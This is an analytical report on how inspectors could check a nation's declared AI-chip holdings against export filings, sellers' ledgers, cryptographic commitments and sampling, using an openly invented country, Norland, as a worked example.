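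*Part 762* of the American export rules requires companies to keep records of what they export, including contracts, correspondence, notes, books of account and financial records. A company must produce them free of charge when BIS, the export licensing agency, asks for them. If the company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. The duty also applies to companies abroad that the export rules cover, although an American court has less power over them.

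Companies must keep each record for five years after the export, or after any later re-export or diversion they know about. Chips that belong in a baseline declaration can outlast their records. A company that exported A100s in 2020 and heard nothing more about them could lawfully have destroyed the records by the end of 2025, even though some of those chips are still running. But once an agency has asked for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission. BIS could therefore preserve the remaining records by sending companies a letter requesting them at the start of treaty negotiations.

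Part 762 requires serial numbers only for certain firearms. Companies must keep records they have "made or obtained", so they have to keep any packing list that includes GPU serial numbers, but they don't have to create one. They don't have to keep warranty certificates or sales summaries. Companies that store scanned documents must be able to find them by party, country or document number, but not necessarily by serial number.

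Inventory logs aren't on the list either. Avellar and Grunewald describe an exception for Data Center Validated End Users, but the export rule of November 2026 abolished that programme, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS could still write the same duty into individual licences.

The rules also barely cover ordinary sales inside the United States, so an inspector checking an American declaration would need a different legal power to see the sales records for most of the chips it lists. Congress has one, since its committees can subpoena companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises by Democrats, who will control both chambers in January 2027, to investigate Nvidia and other technology companies. However, a committee would collect records for its own inquiry and might publish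 them.

### The questionnaire of 2021

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies that made or bought semiconductors to answer a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked chipmakers to name the three largest customers for each product and give each customer's share of that product's sales. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned that she had other tools if companies didn't cooperate.

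The department received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. But TSMC said its response contained no customer-specific data, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly left out confidential customer details too. The department's summary in January 2022 consisted of totals and medians. It reported, for example, that the median buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

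Raimondo could probably have forced at least the companies that operate in the United States to provide the missing names, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government compel answers to industry surveys, but she didn't use that power. TSMC and Samsung also keep their main customer files in Taiwan and South Korea, and South Korea's government had expressed concern about the request. An inspectorate that relied on voluntary answers would probably also get plenty of totals but few customer names.

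### Serial numbers for thermal cameras

Foundries now have to report on some of their customers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry making advanced chips for certain designers to tell BIS every quarter who the designer is, which products the foundry made and how many it sold. BIS's *Part 743* exempts sales to designers that are both "approved" and "authorized". Nvidia was on the first list of approved designers, so these reports probably leave out most of the world's accelerators. In April, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for other designers to apply for approval to 31 December 2026.

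The reports are more useful for finding an obscure designer that orders chips for someone else, but they wouldn't identify who buys the finished accelerators.

Part 743 also has two older rules that require serial numbers. Exporters of high-performance computers to a listed group of countries must give BIS the serial numbers, the end user's name and address, the carrier and the waybill number by the end of the following month. Exporters who send more than 100 of certain thermal cameras to most allied countries without an individual licence must report each camera's serial number, if it has one. Some AI servers may already be fast enough to fall under the computer rule, but only if they go to a listed country. BIS could therefore base a serial-number report for accelerators on these existing rules, mainly by extending the list of goods and countries.

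Sellers may also have to know more about where their products go than their published accounts suggest. A January 2026 licence rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers "for end use in the United States". A company can't show that it meets this condition without counting its American deliveries by where customers will use them, and an inspector could ask for that count.

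### Monthly reports on five countries

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. To use that exemption, the exporter must file monthly reports (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). According to The National Law Review, each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its stock code, the quantity and the date.

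These reports would fill a gap in Nvidia's published figures. If an American cloud company buys 10,000 GPUs and puts them in Johor, Nvidia counts the sale as American revenue in its regional table, but the monthly report should list the GPUs under Malaysia. If the company later moves its own servers there from Virginia, it becomes the exporter and should file the report itself. The published list of fields doesn't include serial numbers, so if a GPU were found in Shanghai, BIS couldn't tell from the report alone whether it was one of those sent to Johor.

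Other recipients in the five countries need a licence, and the licence files should be fairly detailed. In August 2026, the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile required a purchase order with every application for AI chips, and BIS generally limited the licence to the quantity on the order. The approved quantity is therefore a better guide to what a buyer meant to purchase, but it doesn't prove delivery.

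The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data center in the world that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. This unit multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750, and also reports that Malaysia will make its data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use.)

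An exporter must "obtain and be able to provide" information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether they have Chinese owners, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This information could identify the Chinese developers who rent GPUs abroad and do not appear in sales records. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

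The part of the rule that covers renting out computing power may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress hasn't passed a bill to extend BIS's authority, and that BIS used to say such rentals were outside its rules. The monthly reports look safer because they concern physical exports.

The reports may also contain little at first. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times story, says Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries. Singapore's deputy prime minister couldn't confirm the halt, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions*. The monthly reports don't cover deliveries from before November 2026, which is a bigger problem for a baseline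 declaration.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, could add reports about diverted chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year to write rules for reporting chips that move without permission or change end users.

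Accounts differ on whether the bill would make location checks compulsory. ZDNet Korea says it wouldn't force companies to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and would accept some existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a release from the House China committee, says the bill would require the department to introduce location verification. Both could be right if a company is allowed to verify a chip's location without building a tracker into it.

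The bill is most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate version included it but that the administration hadn't endorsed it. The Senate version came from the Senate Armed Services Committee, whereas the full House had passed its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still considering the chip bills on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple passing as high as 65%.

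| Record | Whom it names | Serial numbers | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export papers under Part 762 | Buyer and other parties | Only if the company wrote them down | Destination, plus any later move the company knows of |
| Foundries' quarterly reports | The chip's designer | No | No |
| Monthly reports under the November 2026 rule | Parties, parents and end users | Not among the published fields | Destination at export |
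| Customer checks under the November 2026 rule | Possibly the data center's customers and their owners | No | The data center that the exporter supplies |
| Reports under the Chip Security Act, if it passes | Depends on the department's rules | Depends on the department's rules | Possibly, through location checks |

Companies would file diversion reports only when something had gone wrong, so the reports would not give a full record of sales. But a company can't notice that a chip has been diverted unless it knows who is supposed to have it, so the bill would give sellers a reason to keep better customer records.

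### "In the national interest"

Even if BIS had perfect records, it couldn't freely share them with an international inspectorate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires licence applications and related information to be withheld from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that releasing them is "in the national interest". A separate law keeps export filings from the public unless the secretary determines that withholding them would be "contrary to the national interest".

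Both laws are about public disclosure, and a confidential transfer to inspectors isn't obviously public. But the regulations on export filings are stricter and forbid exporters to hand over an official filing for "nonofficial purposes", which include any use by foreign governments. The commerce secretary can make an exception in the national interest, with safeguards.

Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals company secrets "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law" personally faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The secrets it protects include the "amount or source of any income", which closely describes the contents of a customer ledger. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation can authorise disclosure only if it rests on a power granted by Congress. The safest course would therefore be for Congress to pass a law that lets officials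 share the records with a named inspectorate.

These laws mainly restrict the government. Nvidia could show inspectors its ledger without going through BIS if it relied on invoices and delivery records instead of its official export filings. Its contracts with customers would then be the main obstacle.

China has a similar restriction, but a different party gives permission. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the relevant Chinese authorities. An international inspectorate may not count as such a body, but China also restricts exports of "important data" and state secrets, and officials could classify Huawei's customer list as either. The law also requires the authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to treaties China has joined, so an agreement could let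 inspectors see the records, though the Chinese government would still control which ones left the country.

A dispute over audits shows that China can reverse a refusal to open company records to foreign inspectors. For years it kept American regulators from inspecting the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares, and in August 2022 the two sides reached an agreement. American inspectors then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audit papers they chose themselves. They could read some sensitive items, such as personal data, but not copy them. In December 2022 the American regulator said it had received complete access. China would have much less to lose by refusing a request for Huawei's ledger than it did in the audit dispute, unless an agreement attached a comparable penalty.

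### Secrets in Vienna and The Hague

The nuclear and chemical agreements let inspectors see company data by limiting what happens to it afterwards. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency generally can't pass what it learns to other states, and only staff who need the information may see it. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can have inspectors study the design on its own premises instead of sending the agency a copy, as long as the design stays available for them to examine again.

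Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can mark its data as confidential, and the OPCW then restricts who may handle it. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission hears disputes about leaks. The OPCW isn't liable if an employee leaks a secret, but the American law implementing the convention partly makes up for this by letting companies seek damages from the American government for harm done by international inspectors. The same law allows officials to give the OPCW confidential business information, so it is a good template for the authorisation that chip records would need.

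Rules like these don't stop a government from misusing an inspectorate. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq. China would have that case in mind if someone proposed sending Huawei's records to an inspectorate with American staff. Inspectors are easier to trust if they read the records at the company and don't take any data away.

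### What the companies stand to lose

Prices are the most obvious thing a chipmaker would want to keep secret in its sales records. If a leak led Nvidia's smaller customers, who account for about half of its compute revenue, to demand a 5% discount like a hyperscaler's, the company could lose about $1.3 billion a quarter at its January 2026 sales level. But inspectors don't need prices to find missing chips, so Nvidia could give them only serial numbers, models, buyers, delivery addresses and dates.

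Prices help to show that a ledger is complete, because the sales in it should add up to the revenue in the company's accounts. If inspectors can't see prices, an accredited auditor could check the total and tell them only whether it matched. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditors of this kind for export controls, but no accreditation system exists yet. If the chipmaker chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have a reason to overlook problems. For an agreement between rivals, both sides should approve a pool of firms, and the inspectorate should assign one to each company.

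Accelerators have often been scarce, and a ledger also shows who got them first. Microsoft could learn a lot from Google's delivery dates, and either could learn from a list of unfilled orders. Inspectors don't need the unfilled orders, because a baseline declaration covers only chips that already exist. Inspectors could read the past deliveries on a computer at Nvidia's office, with no network connection and no way to make copies. With millions of serial numbers to compare, they would need to run a matching program there and leave with only the mismatches. An inspector could still remember that one customer had received 300,000 GPUs, but would find it much harder to take the rest of the ledger.

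Military buyers are harder to accommodate, because a government won't want foreign inspectors to know which weapons laboratory bought 5,000 GPUs or where it put them. Inspectors could accept the serial numbers of those GPUs without the buyer's name or address, and count all 5,000 toward the country's total. If the government could leave such sales out of the records altogether, it could hide an undeclared cluster. Even with the sales included, inspectors would need some way to confirm that the same GPUs weren't also being used to account for missing ones elsewhere on the register, such as a rule that no serial number may appear twice.

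Non-disclosure contracts may forbid a vendor to reveal what a customer bought. They usually exempt disclosures that the law requires, so a legal order would protect Nvidia from a lawsuit better than a voluntary request would. Contracts under foreign law may have narrower exemptions. If a contract still prevented disclosure, inspectors could start with serial numbers alone and ask for the customer's name only when a chip was missing from the register.

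### Fixing the ledger before opening it

The company keeps the ledger in all of these designs, so if inspectors ask about one GPU, the company could change that GPU's row before showing it to them. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the contents of the whole ledger while they are still secret.

It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string. The procedure for Nvidia's ledger would be as follows.

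1. Nvidia makes one row for each GPU, with separate entries for serial number, model, buyer, delivery address, date and price. It sorts the rows by serial number.
2. It attaches a long random number to each entry and calculates the hash of the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could try the names of likely buyers until one produced the right hash.
3. It combines the hashes in each row into one, then combines the rows in pairs, the pairs in pairs, and so on, until a single hash represents the whole ledger.
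4. It gives inspectors that final hash and the number of rows. Only then do the inspectors choose which rows to see, for example by drawing lots.
5. For each chosen row, Nvidia reveals the entries that inspectors are entitled to read and the random numbers attached to them. For everything else, including the price, it supplies only hashes. The inspectors repeat the calculation and check that they get the same final hash.

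If Nvidia had changed the delivery address from Malaysia to India after step 4, the row's hash and the final hash would both have changed. The check is also practical, because inspectors need only 23 other hashes to connect a row to the final hash in a ledger of 7 million GPUs. Each of those hashes comes from one round of pairing, and 23 rounds are enough for 2²³, or about 8.4 million, rows.

Sorting the rows lets Nvidia prove that a GPU isn't in the ledger. If inspectors find a GPU in a rack and Nvidia says it has no record of it, Nvidia can open the rows on either side of where it would appear to show that there is nothing between them. Inspectors would then have evidence that the ledger was incomplete, and Nvidia couldn't quietly add the GPU later.

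The commitment proves only that the ledger hasn't changed. If Nvidia left out 10,000 GPUs before step 4, or if a customer lied to Nvidia about where the GPUs were going, the hashes would still match. Detecting either problem would require an auditor or a second set of records.

A company could also commit to its ledger long before any agreement exists. Nvidia could deposit a hash of its past sales with a neutral body today, without revealing its customers, and deposit a new one every quarter. If a government pressed it to alter the ledger five years later, the altered ledger would not match the old hash. Nvidia would have to keep the ledger and the random numbers used to make the hash throughout, because the hash is useless without them. American export rules, however, would let it discard much of the paperwork after five years.

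## How would an inspector test a declaration against sales records?

Inspectors can test a country's declaration against sales records by checking whether the totals agree or by looking for individual chips. Checking totals needs much less access, because estimates are enough, but it leaves far more room to hide chips.

Norland, an invented country with invented figures, can serve as an example of both. It declares that it held 930,000 AI accelerators at the end of 2026.

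### Norland's balance

To check the total, inspectors work out how many accelerators Norland ought to have and subtract the number it declared:

*expected stock = opening stock + domestic deliveries + imports − exports − retirements*

*unexplained remainder = expected stock − declared stock*

The opening stock is the number of accelerators Norland held on a chosen start date, here the beginning of 2024. No earlier declaration exists, so inspectors have to estimate this number from older sales. Domestic deliveries are accelerators that Norland's chipmaker sold to customers in Norland.

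| | Estimate | Error range | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 150,000 | ±30,000 | Sellers have discarded some old records |
| Domestic deliveries | +300,000 | ±40,000 | The chipmaker publishes revenue, not units |
| Imports | +680,000 | ±75,000 | Customs codes are too broad |
| Exports | −60,000 | ±25,000 | Small brokers sell used servers abroad |
| Retirements | −70,000 | ±30,000 | Failure rates are uncertain |
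| Expected stock | 1,000,000 | ±98,000 | |
| Declared stock | 930,000 | | |
| Unexplained remainder | 70,000 | ±98,000 | |

Each range is wide enough to include the true figure 95% of the time. If the five errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and inspectors can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. In thousands of chips, this gives

*√(30² + 40² + 75² + 25² + 30²) = 98*

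The remainder of 70,000 is smaller than the error of 98,000, so Norland may have declared everything, but it could also have left out as many as 168,000 chips if its true stock is at the top of the range. A declaration of 700,000 would suggest undeclared chips, because the remainder would be 300,000, about three times the error.

A government that knew the size of the error in the sales-based estimate could hide chips within it. If Norland had a million accelerators and the error were 10%, it could hide about 100,000. It could declare 905,000, for example, and the missing 95,000 would be within the error.

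Better import data would reduce the combined error most. Halving the import error would lower the combined error to about 74,000, while removing the export error altogether would lower it only to 95,000.

The errors may not be independent, however. If inspectors calculated both imports and domestic deliveries from revenue and assumed too low a price, both estimates would be too high. Because those two errors would move together, the combined error would be about 125,000. Inspectors could also count the same chips twice. For example, a server builder in Norland might import 20,000 accelerators and sell them to local customers in finished servers. If inspectors counted the chips as both imports and domestic deliveries, Norland would seem to be hiding 20,000 even if its declaration were accurate.

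Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, do a similar subtraction for the whole world. They start from Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners as a group. They expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit seems too optimistic, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, and a state could build a hidden cluster from chips that one of its companies is known to have bought.

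### From the register or from the ledger

Suppose inspectors now get access to the sellers' ledgers, and the ledgers agree with the estimates. The ledgers list 1.13 million accelerators that went to Norland, each with a serial number. Norland provides the serial numbers of 130,000 that it says it has exported or scrapped, and inspectors check those claims separately. The other million should all be on Norland's register.

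Inspectors could pick 300 chips from the register and ask to see them. This check can reveal that an owner has secretly resold a chip, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out, but not that Norland left a chip off the register.

To find omitted chips, inspectors have to pick chips from the sellers' ledgers and look for each one on the register. Financial auditors also distinguish between the directions of a check when they examine a company's stock. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, a British auditing standard, describes test counts from the records to the goods and from the goods to the records. McGraw Hill's teaching case *Willis & Adams International* calls the second a "floor to sheet" test and explains that it mainly checks whether the records are complete and accurate.

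Inspectors can choose a rack in a data center they already know about, read the serial numbers, and check that they are on the register. They can't do this at a site that Norland has kept secret, but the ledger lets them pick chips from such a site without knowing where it is.

Inspectors who can run a matching program on the whole ledger can find the mismatches without sampling. They may still need to sample the mismatches for follow-up, because nobody can investigate tens of thousands by hand. If inspectors see only limited samples of sales data, as Scher and colleagues propose, they have to look for mismatches in those samples.

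### Three hundred draws

A simpler version of the sampling formula for export papers works here. If *f* is the fraction of the ledger that is missing from the register, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in *n* random draws is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of the chips are missing from the register, each draw has a 99% chance of picking a registered chip. The chance that 300 draws all pick registered chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing, inspectors need roughly 3/*f* draws for the same 95% chance.

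| Missing from a ledger of one million | Fraction | Chance with 300 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | Almost certain | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 17 | 0.0017% | 0.5% | About 160,000 |

The top row is the amount that Norland could hide within the error of the balance, and 29 draws would probably expose it. The bottom row is a cluster just over the draft treaty's threshold. Inspectors would have to draw about a sixth of the ledger to have a good chance of finding such a cluster, so they might as well match all of it.

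A hidden cluster of a given size is harder to find in a larger stock. Ten thousand missing chips are 1% of a million but 0.1% of 10 million, so inspectors would need 3,000 draws instead of 300. Shavit's figures for a related problem, catching a chip that took part in a forbidden training run, follow the same pattern. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need about 770 samples a year from an owner of 100,000 chips, but about 77,000 from an owner of 10 million.

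The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every chip in the ledger has the same chance of selection. Inspectors must therefore choose the chips themselves, after the seller has fixed the ledger's contents.
- Inspectors always notice when a chip is missing, even if its owner offers a convincing excuse.
- Each draw is independent. This is close enough to true when the sample is a small part of the ledger. (The last row of the table allows for the fact that inspectors wouldn't draw the same chip twice.)

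Inspectors can easily break the independence assumption by accident. If they draw 300 racks of 72 chips, they examine 21,600 chips, but a state that hides chips will probably hide whole racks. The sample then gives only about as much information as 300 independent draws. Sampling invoices can be much worse. If all 10,000 missing chips were on one of 5,000 invoices, a random sample of 300 invoices would have only a 6% chance of including it.

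If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the sales ledger and find them all on the register, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the ledger's chips are missing from the register. In a ledger of a million chips, almost 10,000 could still be missing.

### Chips that no ledger lists

If none of the missing chips are in the ledger, *f* is zero and inspectors have no chance of finding one, however many chips they draw. This can happen in two ways.

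Norland might have bought 50,000 accelerators through a front company in another country. The seller's ledger would list these chips under that country, so inspectors who drew only from sales to Norland would miss them. If they drew from a worldwide ledger of 7 million chips, 300 draws would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 50,000. Inspectors would then ask the other country to show them that chip. It would be unable to, and the search would begin there, though nothing in the ledger would connect the chip to Norland.

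The second way is for the seller to leave chips out of its ledger. Inspectors would most suspect Norland's own chipmaker, because the government has power over it. To check its ledger, they need records from earlier in the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chip production and sales, whose entries inspectors would compare with factory output logs, customs papers and large users' purchase data.

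Suppose each of the chipmaker's accelerators contains two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant mounts them together on a silicon base, which it cuts from a separate packaging wafer. Over the three years, the chipmaker used the following components.

| Component | Amount used | Accelerators this could make |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers, with 40 good dies each | 18,000 | 360,000 |
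| Packaging wafers, with 15 bases each | 24,000 | 360,000 |
| Memory stacks | 2.88 million | 360,000 |

If 5% of the accelerators failed during packaging, 342,000 were left. The chipmaker scrapped 9,000 of these after final testing and has 18,000 unsold in its warehouse, so its ledger should list 315,000 sales. It lists 300,000, so 15,000 accelerators are unaccounted for.

Packaging failures could explain almost the whole gap if the failure rate was 9% instead of 5%. Outsiders have to guess this rate, but the plant tests every package and should know it exactly. Inspectors should therefore ask for the test records before they accuse anyone.

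Timing can also create a false gap between components used and chips sold. A factory uses components months before the company sells the finished chips, so when production is growing, the components used in a year are enough for more chips than the company sold that year. Epoch AI corrects its component estimates for this delay, for growing inventories, and for chips that export controls left unsold.

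Packaging and memory are better evidence than processor wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, in 2025, and a similar share of high-bandwidth memory by value. They used only about 12% of the most advanced processor dies, because phones and ordinary computers need those too. If the four companies had secretly made 5% more accelerators, the extra dies would have been about 0.6% of world output, which would be easy to overlook, but the extra packaging would have been about 4.5% of the world's supply.

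Memory has another advantage in Norland's case, provided the chipmaker imports it. Koopmanschap and Barten name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only producers. Norland could order its own factories to falsify their wafer counts, but changing the delivery records of three foreign companies would be much harder. Inspectors would need the number of stacks from those companies. Epoch AI's public estimates are less useful here because they measure memory in dollars, and converting dollars to stacks requires another guess about prices.

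Inspectors could check future production at the factories themselves, though this would not recover records that a factory has already destroyed. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection of chip factories, including audits of their inventories, could begin within a year. Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines to measure output and monitoring what leaves the site.

### Thirty chips without a match

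Inspectors draw 300 of the million serial numbers that should be on Norland's register, and 30 have no match there. Any large stock will have some mismatches, so inspectors have to find the cause of each one, starting with the explanation that is easiest to check.

| What settles the mismatch | Chips drawn | Equivalent in the whole ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical correction | 9 | 30,000 |
| Query to the seller | 12 | 40,000 |
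| Visit | 6 | 20,000 |
| Nothing; the finding is unresolved | 3 | 10,000 |

Nine of the chips are on the register under the wrong serial number. A clerk typed the letter O instead of a zero, or a technician replaced a board and nobody updated the seller's records. Inspectors can accept a corrected serial number if the repair log or the chip itself confirms it. They should also match each register entry to only one chip in the ledger. Otherwise an owner could account for a missing chip by pointing to one that inspectors had already matched to another chip in the ledger.

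The other 21 really are missing from the register. Scaled up to a ledger of a million chips, they represent 70,000 chips, the same number as the unexplained remainder in the balance.

For these, inspectors write to the seller. Auditors do something similar when they ask a company's customers to confirm how much they owe. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the American standard for such requests, covers how auditors keep control of the process and what they do when a reply differs from the records or never comes. An inspector should write to the seller without going through Norland, and should ask where the seller delivered the chip instead of asking it to confirm that the chip went to Norland. The inspector shouldn't treat a missing reply as confirmation.

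The seller replies that 12 of the chips never reached Norland because the customers changed their orders, and that the ledger still listed the old destination. Inspectors should look for those chips on the other countries' registers before removing them from Norland's total, since falsely reporting a new destination would be an easy way to hide a delivery.

The seller gives delivery addresses in Norland for the remaining nine. Inspectors visit and find six of them in a warehouse, still in their boxes. The owner had registered only the machines it was running. This may be an honest misunderstanding, but the declaration was incomplete, probably by about 20,000 chips, and Norland has to add them.

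The address matters because a site of this size can be hard to find without it. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a single analysis, say that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. At a tenth of that size, a site's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container.

Inspectors also have to guard against deception during the visit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company send a rack map, an inventory with serial numbers and the names of its representatives beforehand, and that inspectors check the representatives' identities on arrival. They note that one defendant in the Supermicro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Baker adds that inspectors should look in rooms that supposedly contain no chips and watch the exits, so that staff can't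 move chips out of one room while inspectors are in another. He also suggests requiring warehouses to keep chips for a minimum time before shipping them, because otherwise the owner could always claim that a missing chip had left the day before.

The last three chips aren't at their delivery addresses, and nobody can say where they went. Three out of 300 is 1%, which would be 10,000 chips in the whole ledger, but the sample is small, so the 95% range runs from about 2,000 to 29,000. The missing chips may have been stolen, sold by a careless owner who didn't keep the invoice, or put to use in a secret data center. They stay in Norland's total until there is evidence of what happened to them.

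Baker and colleagues write that inspectors can respond to ambiguous findings like this by first asking for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If that fails, they can investigate the suspicious companies or sites more intensively than would be practical everywhere. The expense and disruption of such an investigation would also give states a reason to keep their records in order.

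Suppose all three chips came from one reseller, which sold 12,000 accelerators in Norland. Inspectors can stop sampling and check all 12,000 serial numbers against the declaration. If 50 are missing, the reseller probably keeps poor records, and most of the estimated 10,000 missing chips must have come through other sellers. If 9,500 are missing, inspectors have traced most of the 10,000 to this reseller and should demand its invoices and visit its customers.

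If Norland refuses, Baker and colleagues suggest more intrusive checks and, in an emergency, demanding that Norland switch off some or all of its declared clusters during the investigation. A shutdown would be expensive and wouldn't stop an undeclared cluster from running. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a state can't build up a large hidden stock through many gaps that are each too small to punish.
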